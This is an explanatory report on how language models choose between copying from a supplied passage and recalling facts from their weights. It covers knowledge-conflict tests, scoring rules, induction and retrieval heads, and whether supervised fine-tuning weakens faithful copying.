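# Copying from Context and Recalling from Memory in Language Models, and How Supervised Fine-Tuning Changes Faithful Copying

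## What do copying from context and recalling from memory mean?

A large language model is a program that continues text, and it can draw an answer from its context or its weights. The context is the text in the prompt, such as a document the user has pasted in. The weights are the billions of numbers set during training, and they let a model produce facts without supporting text in the prompt. Researchers call these facts parametric knowledge, or memory for short. Context and memory usually agree, and when they do, nobody can tell from the answer which one it came from.

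Suppose a model is given a passage containing the sentence "The capital of France is Lyon" and is then asked for the capital of France. It answers "Lyon" if it copies from context and "Paris" if it recalls from memory. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) formalised such cases as knowledge conflicts, in which the supplied text contradicts what the model stored in its weights during training.

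### Where the two abilities come from

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token; software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is then a product with one factor for each token, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out. For a text of three tokens a, b and c it is

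$$p(a, b, c) = p(a) \cdot p(b \mid a) \cdot p(c \mid a, b)$$

where the upright bar means "given". Pretraining adjusts the weights to make this probability high across a very large body of text. Storing facts helps with that, because in ordinary prose the word after "the capital of France is" is usually "Paris". Copying helps too. A news story that introduces an unknown councillor in its first line will use her name again further down, and no stored fact predicts it. The model has to fetch the name from earlier in the text, a job for attention heads, the components that move information from earlier tokens to the current one. A pretrained model, also called a base model, therefore has reason to acquire both abilities before anyone teaches it to answer questions.

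Answering questions is a separate matter. Lambert's example happens to be the same capital: a base model that receives the bare question may carry on with further questions, about Germany and then Italy, as if the prompt had opened a quiz. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes this. Developers collect prompts with target answers, often written by people, and train the model further to raise the probability of those answers. When the prompts are instructions, the procedure goes by the name of instruction tuning. A chat template, a set of special markers, shows the model which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026), in *WildTrace*, give the cross-entropy loss that SFT minimises. For a single prompt q whose target answer has the tokens y₁ to y_N, it comes to

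$$\text{loss} = -\big[\ln p(y_1 \mid q) + \ln p(y_2 \mid q, y_1) + \dots + \ln p(y_N \mid q, y_1, \dots, y_{N-1})\big]$$

Here p is the probability the model assigns to each target token given the prompt and the earlier target tokens. Training lowers the average of this loss over the dataset. Pretraining uses the same loss, but on every token. In SFT, developers usually mask the prompt in the loss, so the passage about Lyon still influences the prediction, but the model isn't trained to predict the passage itself.

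Suppose that in the example "Lyon" is a single token and the target answer, and the model gives it a probability of 0.6. The loss is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51, and training that raises the probability to 0.9 reduces the loss to about 0.11. If the target for the same passage were "Paris" instead, training would raise the probability of "Paris" and lower that of "Lyon". The loss doesn't compare the target with the passage, so whether SFT strengthens or weakens copying must depend at least partly on what the targets contain and whether the passage supports them.

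SFT also usually makes smaller adjustments to the weights than pretraining and uses far fewer tokens. Lambert puts its usual learning rate, which scales the size of each adjustment, at a tenth to a hundredth of the pretraining rate. The open OLMo 2 models, for instance, went from a peak rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining to 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT. These differences don't establish how much SFT can destroy, since small changes to weights can have large effects on behaviour, but they are a reason for caution about claims that it "erases" what a model has learned.

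Two further kinds of training often follow. In preference training, a person or another model marks the better of two answers to the same prompt. In the older method, developers fit a reward model to these judgements and then train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the starting model. A preference pair can therefore mark "Paris" as the wrong answer to the Lyon passage, whereas an SFT example contains only the answer to imitate.

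In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a reward model or an automatic checker scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. One common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If all the sampled answers are "Paris" and earn the same reward, none scores above or below the average, so the model learns nothing from the reward.

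A released chat model has often been through every one of these stages. Comparing it with its base model measures their combined effect, so any difference may have little to do with SFT. To attribute a difference to one stage, researchers have to save the model after each stage, as Zhang and colleagues did (for a different purpose) when they took a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in turn.

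### Copying, faithfulness and truth

People use "copying" loosely to describe what they want a model to do with a document. Verbatim copying means reproducing the document's words in order. An answer is faithful, or grounded, if it states only what the document supports, even in different words. An answer is true if it matches the facts, regardless of what the document says.

Suppose the passage reads: "The capital of France is Lyon. The Rhône meets the Saône in Lyon. Some visitors wrongly believe that the capital of France is Nice." Five possible answers show that an answer can have some of the properties without the others.

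| Answer | Verbatim | Faithful | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Rhône meets the Saône in Lyon. | yes | yes | yes |
| The capital of France is Lyon. | yes | yes | no |
| Lyon is the French capital. | no | yes | no |
| The capital of France is Nice. | yes | no | no |
| The capital of France is Paris. | no | no | yes |

People tend to overlook the answer "Nice". It copies six words exactly but misrepresents the passage, because it leaves out the clause that marks the belief as mistaken.

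Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) made similar distinctions in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. They say a summary contains a hallucination if the source document doesn't support some span of it. Paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document don't count. A hallucination is intrinsic if it misrepresents material from the document ("Nice") and extrinsic if it adds material from outside ("Paris"). "Paris" is also a factual hallucination, which is an unsupported statement that happens to be correct.

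*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses a finer scheme, in which D is the document, s is a sentence in the summary and E is knowledge of the outside world. Support is explicit if D implies s and every event, relation or state in s has an equivalent in D. It is implicit if D implies s without such a one-to-one match. A sentence contradicts the document if D implies its negation. It is fabricated if D neither implies nor contradicts it, and D and E together don't imply it either. The remaining sentences are those that D alone doesn't imply but D and E together do. In the paper's example, a model summarised a news story about the golfer Jack Nicklaus and his green jackets by writing that he had won the Masters Tournament six times. The story doesn't mention the Masters, so only a reader who follows golf will find the sentence fully supported.

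Ding and colleagues assume that the document and the outside world don't contradict each other. The Lyon passage is useful because it is designed to break that assumption. France has only one capital, so "Paris" clearly contradicts the passage.

Papers use the terms "factuality" and "groundedness" inconsistently. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) points out that Maynez and colleagues measure factuality against world knowledge, while other researchers measure it against the source text, which makes it the same as faithfulness. "Groundedness" sounds like agreement with a source text, but *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) lists it among the names for agreement with the real world. A paper that reports improved factuality may therefore have measured either property, and readers have to check its scoring procedure to find out which.

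Researchers also disagree about whether strict faithfulness is always the goal. Maynez and colleagues accept background knowledge that is not in the source if it is correct and improves the summary. But adding outside knowledge is a defect when a clerk wants the figure on an invoice.

### How a knowledge-conflict test works

The test has two passes. In the closed-book pass, the model answers a question about the capital of France with no passage in the prompt, and the answer "Paris" shows that it has memorized the fact. In the second pass, the prompt has the sentence about Lyon before the same question, and the test records which city the model names.

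The France example imitates the prompts that Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) used in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question asking for the capital of Poland. They made 62,992 prompts by pairing 248 countries with other countries' capitals. Longpre and colleagues used longer passages. They took a question, its answer and a document containing the answer, and replaced every mention of the answer with another name of the same type, for example changing the country on which the United States declared war in 1917 from Germany to Taiwan.

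The result is hard to interpret without a closed-book pass. A model that never answers "Paris" may be following its prompt closely, or its weights may never have held the fact, in which case there was no conflict to resolve. For this reason, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (*Memory vs. Context?*, 2026) measured recall without any contradicting sentence. Longpre and colleagues instead kept the questions that a model answered correctly with the unaltered document in the prompt. This is a weaker guarantee that the model had memorized the answer, since it could have read it in the document.

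Experimenters also have to decide whether to keep items that the model remembers incorrectly. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023) keeps items with wrong closed-book answers, such as "Marseille", because those answers are stored in the parameters too. It discards only items where the model replies "Unknown". Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, keep only items the model answers correctly, which left 1,089 of 4,000 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They then used the same list for every later version of the model, so that a change in the score could not come from a change in the questions.

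The wording of the prompt determines what the test measures. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) wrote several versions of the prompt: a bare contradicting sentence before the question, a conversation in which the model has already given its own answer before a new source disagrees, an instruction to use only the document, and an instruction to use the model's own knowledge. Under the last instruction, the remembered answer, "Paris", is what the prompt asked for, so it would be wrong to mark it as a failure to follow the context.

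### Why the scoring rule matters

Suppose a model is tested on 100 questions where the context conflicts with what it memorised. It gives the context's answer 50 times, the memorised answer 20 times, and neither 30 times. Those 30 responses might be refusals, hedges or a third city. The context-following rate is 50% over all 100 questions, but 71% over the 70 where the model gave either the context's answer or the memorised one.

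Both denominators are in use. The memorisation ratio of Longpre and colleagues is

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

where p_o is the share of original (memorised) answers and p_s the share of substitute answers, the ones from the passage. Here it comes to 20/70, or 29%. Gupta and Gupta's update rate is the other side of the same fraction, 50/70. Neither contains the 30. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) adds that a low memorisation ratio can include questions whose original answer the model never had, which is the closed-book problem again.

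Jeripity Venkata analysed the undecided answers in four ways. Applied to the example, they give:

| Treatment of the 30 undecided answers | Context | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 71% | 29% |
| Keep them as a third category | 50% | 20% |
| Count them as memory | 50% | 50% |
| Count them as context | 80% | 20% |

The choice of denominator can even reverse the direction of a change. Suppose fine-tuning teaches this model to always commit to an answer, and it now gives 60 context answers and 40 memory answers. Context-following has risen from 50% to 60% as a share of all items, but fallen from 71% to 60% as a share of decided items. Someone testing whether fine-tuning harms copying could report either result from the same outputs. Gupta and Gupta recommend that experiments that intervene inside the network fix the denominator before the intervention and report the undecided share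 separately, and the same argument applies to training.

It can also be hard to measure which answer a reply gives. Many studies search the output for a string, but "The passage gives Lyon, but the capital of France is Paris" contains both cities, even though a human reader can easily tell which one it asserts. Gupta and Gupta checked their string matching against a second language model, which they told to grade only the answer a reply commits to. Jeripity Venkata matched words of at least six characters and acknowledges that this can miss short surnames. It would also miss "Lyon" and "Paris". Fouilhé and colleagues compared a string search with a measure that picks whichever of the two candidate cities has the higher probability. This measure removes the ambiguity, but it can't record that the answer is neither city.

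All these tests score short answers, usually a name. For a name, copying verbatim and being faithful are nearly the same, because there is only one natural way to write "Lyon". A model can much more easily write a summary that is faithful without copying, or one that copies and still misleads, so a high score on capital cities is weak evidence of how faithfully it summarizes.

### Why it matters, and the claim under test

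People now routinely give a model a document and ask it to answer from that document, summarise it or pull records out of it. Ding and colleagues name finance and healthcare as fields where faithfulness is critical. If a discharge letter lists an unusual dose and the model writes down the usual one, the output looks plausible, perhaps more plausible than the letter, and nothing in it alerts the reader to the error. Facts also go out of date. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of football's world champions. Argentina held the title from 2022 until it lost the 2026 final to Spain, so a model trained before that final has to rely on the prompt instead of its memory. They also note the opposite case, in which an attacker plants false information in the prompt and the model should rely on its memory.

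Nearly every model that people use for such work has been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). This report tests the claim that SFT, which trains a model on written answers, erases the faithful copying that a pretrained model has. Summarisation is a natural task for testing this, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) includes an early experiment that trained models to summarise articles. The claim combines three assertions that need different evidence. Showing that faithful copying declines at all requires comparing the same model before and after further training, under one scoring rule. Attributing the decline to SFT requires a comparison that separates its effect from that of any later training. The assertion that SFT erases the ability is stronger still. If a different prompt or a small intervention inside the network brings "Lyon" back, the model still had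 the ability but had stopped using it.

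## How does a language model copy from its prompt?

Nobody programs a copy function into a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Training produces one. A transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for every token in the prompt and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the vector x of token i after layer ℓ as

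$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here a comes from the layer's attention heads, and m comes from its feed-forward part, which processes each token's vector separately. Only the attention heads move information between tokens. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A softmax function then converts these scores into probabilities.

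An attention head works like a lookup. It computes a query from the current token's vector and a key from the vector of each token so far. It then attends to the tokens whose keys best match the query, meaning it gives them the most weight. The head also computes a value from each token's vector and adds the weighted average of these values to the current token's vector.

### The induction circuit

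Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, worked out how two such heads can copy when one passes its output to the other. They studied very small transformers without feed-forward layers, where they could trace the whole computation. They named the second head an induction head.

Suppose the news story about the unknown councillor contains the tokens "Vesna Pohl resigned . Vesna", and the model has to predict the next token. In an early layer, a previous-token head records at each position which token came before it. In a later layer, the induction head forms a query from the current token, "Vesna", and compares it with those records.

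| Position | Token | Mark from the earlier head | Match with the query "Vesna" | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vesna | none | 0 | 0.02 |
| 2 | Pohl | comes after "Vesna" | 4 | 0.93 |
| 3 | resigned | comes after "Pohl" | 0 | 0.02 |
| 4 | . | comes after "resigned" | 0 | 0.02 |
| 5 | Vesna | comes after "." | 0 | 0.02 |

The match scores are invented, and the softmax converts them to weights. Position 2 gets a weight of e⁴ / (e⁴ + 4) ≈ 0.93, so the head attends almost entirely to that position, copies the identity of the token there and raises the logit of "Pohl".

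The circuit works because the keys are shifted by one token. The key at position 2 describes the token at position 1, so when the head matches "Vesna", it attends to the surname that came after it. An earlier layer first has to write the information about the previous token into each position, and Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer models but not in one-layer models. Heads in one-layer models copy more crudely, by raising the probability of an earlier token wherever it could plausibly come next. This causes errors, because a head that raises the probability of both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" also has to raise the probability of "keep in bay".

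Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested this explanation by building the shift into the architecture, letting each head blend a token's key with the key of the token before it. One-layer models showed a jump in in-context learning only with this change. In-context learning here means predicting later tokens in a text better than early ones, measured as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token.

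They also gave a working definition of induction heads, based on showing the model a random sequence of tokens twice. During the repeat, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time, and raises that token's logit. Because the tokens are random, the model can't predict them from what it learned in training, so the test isolates copying.

Induction heads appear early and suddenly. In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, the heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, perhaps 1–2% of the way through for a large model. Over the same period, the measure of in-context learning rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss when it is computed with natural logarithms). Models therefore learn this kind of copying long before SFT.

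Copying can also make predictions worse. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, "Dursley" comes after "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. Once the induction heads had formed, the model was worse at predicting "Potter" than before, because it now predicted another "Dursley".

It is less certain how much of in-context learning depends on these heads. Olsson and colleagues found that removing them from small models greatly reduced in-context learning, but had only correlational evidence for their largest models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports what happened when induction heads were removed from somewhat larger models tested on synthetic token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters then predicted no better than chance, and one with 3 billion did slightly better than chance. Removing the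 same number of other heads had little or no effect.

Induction is enough for some knowledge-conflict prompts. In the prompt "The capital of France is Lyon. The capital of France is", the closing words repeat an earlier run of tokens that was followed by "Lyon". But if a user asks which city the French government sits in, there is no earlier run of tokens to match. Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads in large models match similar tokens as well as identical ones. Later work found heads that specialise in copying meaning.

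### Copying tokens and copying words

Tokenizers often split a word into several tokens. For example, "waxwing" becomes "w", "ax" and "wing". An ordinary induction head copies these tokens one at a time. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) call this a token induction head and describe a second type, the concept induction head, which copies the whole word.

They found both types by patching, which means recording a component's output in one run of the model and inserting it into another. The clean prompt has a string of random tokens, then "waxwing", then a line break, then the same random tokens again and the single token "w". A corrupted prompt has different tokens before the line break, so it gives the model nothing to copy from. For each head in turn, the experimenters took its output at the last random token of the clean prompt, inserted it at the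 same place in the corrupted one, and measured how far the probability of "ax" rose after the "w". Averaged over a set C of 1,024 names and phrases, this gives

$$\text{concept score}(h) = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{c \in C} \big[ P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted, with } h \text{ patched}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted}) \big]$$

where c₂ is the second token of the word. If patching a head raises the probability of "ax" from 0.02 to 0.12, "waxwing" contributes 0.10 to its score. The choice of the second token is what makes the test informative. At the patched position the next token is "w", so a head that makes "ax" more likely one step later must have carried more than the next token. For the token score, they replaced the words with random tokens and measured the probability of the first one.

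The heads with the highest token scores were mostly different from those with the highest concept scores, and the two groups attended to different tokens. When Llama-2-7B was about to copy "windowpane", which is split into "window", "p" and "ane", the token heads attended to "window" and the concept heads attended to "ane", the last token of the word.

Feucht and colleagues then disabled each group of heads by replacing the heads' outputs with their average over random documents. Given ten words, the model had to produce a parallel list of the same words, their translations, their synonyms or their antonyms. Without its top concept heads, Llama-2-7B got worse at translations, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy. Without its top token heads, it could no longer copy nonsense tokens, but it still copied English words, which it can do with either group of heads. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B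 behaved similarly. The results of removing token heads were less clear for Pythia-6.9B, an older model trained on much less text.

Disabling token heads can make a model paraphrase text it was asked to copy. The experimenters asked Llama-2-7B to repeat a sentence from a novel, in which the narrator rereads, "not without pleasure", his comments on a poet's lines. The intact model repeated it word for word. With the top 32 token heads disabled, out of 1,024 heads, the model changed "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines", reordered the clauses and left out the narrator's pleasure. When asked to copy a short Python loop, Llama-3-8B, also with token heads disabled, wrote a shorter expression that does the same thing. The experimenters chose 32 heads because that was enough to cause paraphrasing but not enough to stop copying altogether.

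So weakened verbatim copying can look like paraphrase, which a reader may mistake for a deliberate change of style. We can't infer the effect of SFT from this experiment, because Feucht and colleagues disabled the heads by hand in pretrained models and did no fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model that rewords its source might have weaker token heads, or it might have intact ones and have learned to reword from its training targets. We can't tell which from its text alone. This kind of paraphrase can also lose content, as with the missing "not without pleasure", even when it adds nothing false.

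### Retrieval heads in long prompts

*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies a task much closer to answering from a document. In a needle-in-a-haystack test, the experimenter hides one sentence, the needle, in a long, unrelated text and asks a question that only the needle answers. One needle in the paper states that the best way to enjoy a sunny day in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park.

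A head copies a token, in their definition, if the token it attends to most lies inside the needle and is also the token the model produces at that moment. Its retrieval score is

$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

where k is the set of tokens in the needle and g_h the set that head h copied. A head that copies 9 of 10 needle tokens scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged this over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and called any head above 0.1 a retrieval head. Only 3–6% of heads qualified, and between 45% and 73% scored zero.

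*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) distinguishes induction heads, which depend on a local repetition of tokens, from retrieval heads, which copy a distant span because a question requires it. The same head could do both.

Masking showed that the models depend on these heads. Masking the top 50, about 5% of all heads, brought every model's needle score below 50, while masking random heads lowered scores much less. With the strongest heads masked, a model recovered only part of the needle, such as the sandwich but not the park. With more masked, it produced a fluent but made-up answer, such as going to the beach. On questions about recent news articles, whose answers were unlikely to be in the weights, masking reduced the F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, by up to 23.1%.

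Wu and colleagues also compared pretrained models with their chat versions, using Mistral-7B and Qwen1.5-14B. The retrieval scores of a base model's heads correlated with those of its derived versions at above 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement. Between unrelated model families, the correlation was below 0.1. The chat versions had been through both SFT and preference training, and largely the same heads still did the copying. This is evidence against the idea that such training routinely destroys these heads. It is weaker evidence about how often a chat model uses them, because the needles were chosen so that the models had no competing answer in memory. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) reports a similar overlap for the heads that matter most in knowledge conflicts.

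Later studies question whether the set of heads is small and fixed. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the score counts only exact copying, so it can miss heads that find a relevant passage and help the model paraphrase or reason about it.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, applied the same definition token by token. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads copied at a typical step, but 238 of the 1,024 copied at some point. When they disabled the heads that were copying at each step, accuracy fell from 100% to zero once 20 were disabled. Disabling the same number of heads that copy most often on average did much less harm. Part of that gap comes from the design, since they identified the active heads by first running the model and seeing which ones copied. Still, the result limits what a correlation of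 average scores can show, because a base model and its chat version could agree on average and yet use different heads for a particular token.

Attempts to strengthen retrieval heads also provide evidence that they matter. In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) had a chat model answer ordinary user prompts twice, once normally and once with its retrieval heads masked, then used DPO to train it to prefer the normal answers. On a benchmark with 128,000-token inputs, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 46.40 to 48.68 points, compared with 47.04 when they masked random heads instead. Its score for answers with citations rose from 3.09 to 5.25, although the training prompts averaged only about 64 tokens. Qwen3-8B gained 0.89 points, but masking random heads worked slightly better for that model. Ma and Okazaki attribute the difference between the two models to Qwen3 spreading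 retrieval over more heads.

### Models with a built-in pointer

The attention heads in an ordinary transformer learn to copy without being designed to, but copying can also be built into a model's architecture. *Pointer Networks* (2015) introduced a network that answers by selecting a position in the input, using its attention weights as the output. This suited problems in which the set of possible answers changes with the input. Later designs combined such a pointer with an ordinary vocabulary, but they became less popular once transformers, whose attention can already reach any earlier token, became standard.

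Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, revived the idea. Their starting point is that about 60% of the tokens in a popular pretraining dataset have already appeared within the preceding few thousand tokens. They give a transformer two ways to predict the next token. The usual output layer gives a distribution p_LM over the whole vocabulary. A new copy-paste head gives each earlier position t a weight α(t) and adds up the weights of positions that hold the same token:

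$$p_{CP}(v) = \sum_{t:\, x_t = v} \alpha(t)$$

The final prediction mixes the two:

$$p(v) = (1 - \lambda)\, p_{LM}(v) + \lambda\, p_{CP}(v), \qquad \lambda = c\,(1 - s)$$

The gate c is the probability that the output layer assigns to a special copy token, which the model never outputs. The sink s is the share of the copy-paste head's attention that goes to no position, which lets the model avoid copying when the context has nothing suitable. Training uses only the usual next-token loss, without labels for when to copy.

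Take the Lyon passage again, with invented numbers. Suppose the copy-paste head puts a total weight of 0.8 on the places where "Lyon" occurs. "Paris" isn't in this passage, so its copy probability is zero. The output layer, which reflects memory more strongly here, gives "Paris" 0.7 and "Lyon" 0.1. With c = 0.8 and s = 0.25, λ is 0.6, and

$$p(\text{Lyon}) = 0.4 \times 0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.52$$

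$$p(\text{Paris}) = 0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0 = 0.28$$

If the gate drops to c = 0.2 and nothing else changes, λ falls to 0.15, giving "Lyon" a probability of about 0.21 and "Paris" about 0.60. The pointer still picks out "Lyon" as well as before, but the model answers "Paris". Ordinary transformers have no single number that corresponds to λ, but the example shows how a model can keep an ability but stop using it.

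Godey and Artzi trained models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters with and without the new head. They counted induction heads using repeated random sequences, as Olsson and colleagues had. On sequences of 128 tokens, the copy-paste models had 4 induction heads and the ordinary ones had 13 to 15, which suggests that the new head did much of the copying that induction heads would otherwise do. The copy-paste models with full attention also copied random sequences almost perfectly at every length. The ordinary full-attention model got worse as the repeat moved further away, and at 2,048 tokens its loss was 13.8, higher than the 10.8 that uniform guessing would give. Pretrained models may therefore copy imperfectly even before anyone fine-tunes them.

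For needle retrieval, they hid a seven-digit number in filler text of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. The average scores depended heavily on how the rest of the network handled context:

| Attention in the rest of the network | Ordinary model | Copy-paste model |
|---|---|---|
| Full: every layer sees all earlier tokens | 49.7 | 54.8 |
| Hybrid: some layers see all tokens, others a window | 58.2 | 83.6 |
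| Sliding window: each layer sees the last 256 tokens | 14.3 | 99.4 |

The longest texts were 16 times longer than anything in pretraining, so these scores partly measure how well a model handles unfamiliar lengths. The sliding-window result is the most informative, because the pointer is the only layer in that model that can directly access a distant number.

Godey and Artzi argue that a pointer helps even models with full attention because the output layer is a bottleneck in training. That layer produces scores for tens of thousands of tokens from a much shorter vector, and the error signal must pass back through it. In their 135-million-parameter models, the signal lost over 99% of its magnitude there. The copy-paste head gives the signal a second route, and when they blocked that route, most of the benefit disappeared. Models that read single bytes, with a vocabulary small enough to avoid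 the bottleneck, gained nothing from the head.

The advantage persisted after SFT on a public instruction dataset. The copy-paste models then scored 1.2 to 5.1 points higher on average on mathematics, coding and instruction-following tasks. These tasks do not measure faithfulness to a document, and it is not known whether the gains hold in models larger than 1.7 billion parameters.

### How recall differs

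When a model answers "Paris" with no passage in the prompt, it has to recall the answer from memory. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where such facts enter the computation. They used prompts such as one asking which city the Space Needle is in (Seattle). Their method, causal tracing, adds noise to the tokens that name the subject, here "Space Needle", so that the model no longer gives the right answer. It then restores one internal state at a time to see which ones bring the answer back. The states that did so were in the feed-forward parts of the middle layers, at the subject's tokens.

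Geva and colleagues traced the information from there to the answer in two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. In their account, the early feed-forward layers processing "The capital of France is" would add many associations, including Paris, to the vector at "France". Information about the relation, "capital", would reach the last token, "is". An attention head in a later layer would then use the relation to extract "Paris" from the vector at "France".

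The researchers tested each step by blocking it. Switching off ten consecutive early feed-forward layers at the subject removed about 88% of the related words that the subject's vector normally encodes, while doing the same to attention removed less than 30%. Preventing the last token from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Attention was the main means of extraction in GPT-2. Its output pointed to the answer in 68.2% of cases, compared with 31.3% for the feed-forward layers.

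Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, confirmed the role of early feed-forward layers in GPT and Llama models, but found that early attention layers contributed more in Qwen-based models. Their first two tests of those attention layers gave conflicting results, as restoring the layers had a large effect but corrupting them had a small one. A third test, which blocked the layers' output entirely, supported the conclusion.

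Recall therefore uses attention too, but the head attends to "France" and extracts an association that the weights supplied, whereas a copying head attends to "Lyon" and passes it on. Wu and colleagues found evidence that copying can be impaired with little effect on recall. Masking retrieval heads barely changed Mistral-7B-Instruct's scores when it answered test questions directly, presumably from memory, but lowered them much more when the model reasoned in writing first and had to refer back to the question and its own earlier steps.

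When the prompt contains the Lyon passage, both processes run at once and add to the same vector at the last token. Researchers call the heads that push the output towards "Lyon" context heads and those that push it towards "Paris" memory heads. If the logit of "Lyon" is 0.5 higher than that of "Paris" and all other tokens have negligible probability, "Lyon" has a probability of 62%. Lowering its logit by 1 reduces this probability to 38%.

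## What decides whether a model follows its prompt or its memory?

Two well-known experiments on knowledge conflicts got seemingly contradictory results, in large part because their passages differed in quality. Longpre and colleagues found that models often gave the answer they had memorised when the passage contained a swapped name. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, ChatGPT followed its prompt about 96% of the time when the passages were fluent and supported a different answer. The fact in question, the earlier conversation and the instructions also matter, and researchers have traced part of the behaviour to individual attention heads.

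### Swapped names and fluent passages

Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned T5, an older Google model, to answer questions from a passage. After fine-tuning on Natural Questions, a general question-answering dataset, it rarely gave the name swapped into the passage more than half the time, and it gave the original answer up to 20% of the time. After fine-tuning on NewsQA, a dataset of questions about news stories, it gave the original answer up to 75% of the time. Many of the remaining answers matched neither name.

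Some of this reliance on memory came from the fine-tuning itself. It was strongest on questions the model had seen in fine-tuning, or similar ones. It also grew when the fine-tuning passages came from a worse search system and so contained the answer less often, as the SFT loss would lead us to expect when the passage doesn't support the target. But when Longpre and colleagues added passages with swapped names to the training data and made the swapped-in name the target, the memorisation ratio on training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%.

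*Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* tested eight models with both kinds of passage. ChatGPT wrote the fluent ones from scratch. One describes Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France and mentions a government website and a royal palace there. The models often answered from memory when the passage had swapped names, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM 2. With fluent passages, they mostly gave the passage's answer. When two fluent passages supported the new answer, ChatGPT's memorisation ratio was 3.7%, which corresponds to the 96% above. Across all eight models, the ratio ranged from 1.7% to 15.8%.

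A model may ignore a swapped name because the rest of the passage still points to the old one. When the experimenters replaced Washington D.C. with London in a sentence about the US capital, the sentence still mentioned the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." Random swaps can also be absurd. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) gives the example of "Heartbreak Hotel" as the team the Lions played on Thanksgiving. Longpre and colleagues made some absurd swaps on purpose, and when they replaced a number or date with a name, the model gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions close to its training data.

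Coherence can't be the whole explanation. The fluent passages also contained more evidence, and the experimenters discarded any that did not clearly support the new answer. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) found the opposite effect in Llama-2-7B. They gave models either a false one-line statement about a capital city or a document that GPT-3.5 had written from that statement. Llama-2-7B answered from memory 46.3% of the time with the single line and 95.5% with the document. For GPT-2 XL, the document lowered the rate from 59.2% to 47.2%.

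The size of the gap is also uncertain. Jeripity Venkata reports a 49-point difference between the 96% rate of following context and a 47% rate of answering from memory, attributed to Longpre and colleagues. These rates measure different behaviors. If a model answers from memory 47% of the time, it can follow the context at most 53% of the time, so the gap in context-following is at least 43 points.

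Models are much less likely to follow a fluent passage that contradicts their memory when the prompt also contains one that agrees with it. With one passage on each side, the memorisation ratio rose to 43.0% for ChatGPT and 65.4% for GPT-4. For some models, the ratio also depended on the order of the passages. PaLM 2's was 38.6% when the agreeing passage came first and 72.2% when the opposing passage did. Cutting the opposing passage down to a bare answer reduced ChatGPT's use of it from 56.7% to 18.8%, but cutting the agreeing passage in the same way made almost no difference.

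### Popular facts, earlier answers and instructions

Jeripity Venkata argues that many contradictory findings arise because researchers compare results from three different situations. When a document stands alone, its quality matters most. When the model has already given its own answer, how well it knows the fact matters most. When the prompt includes an instruction about which source to use, that instruction matters most.

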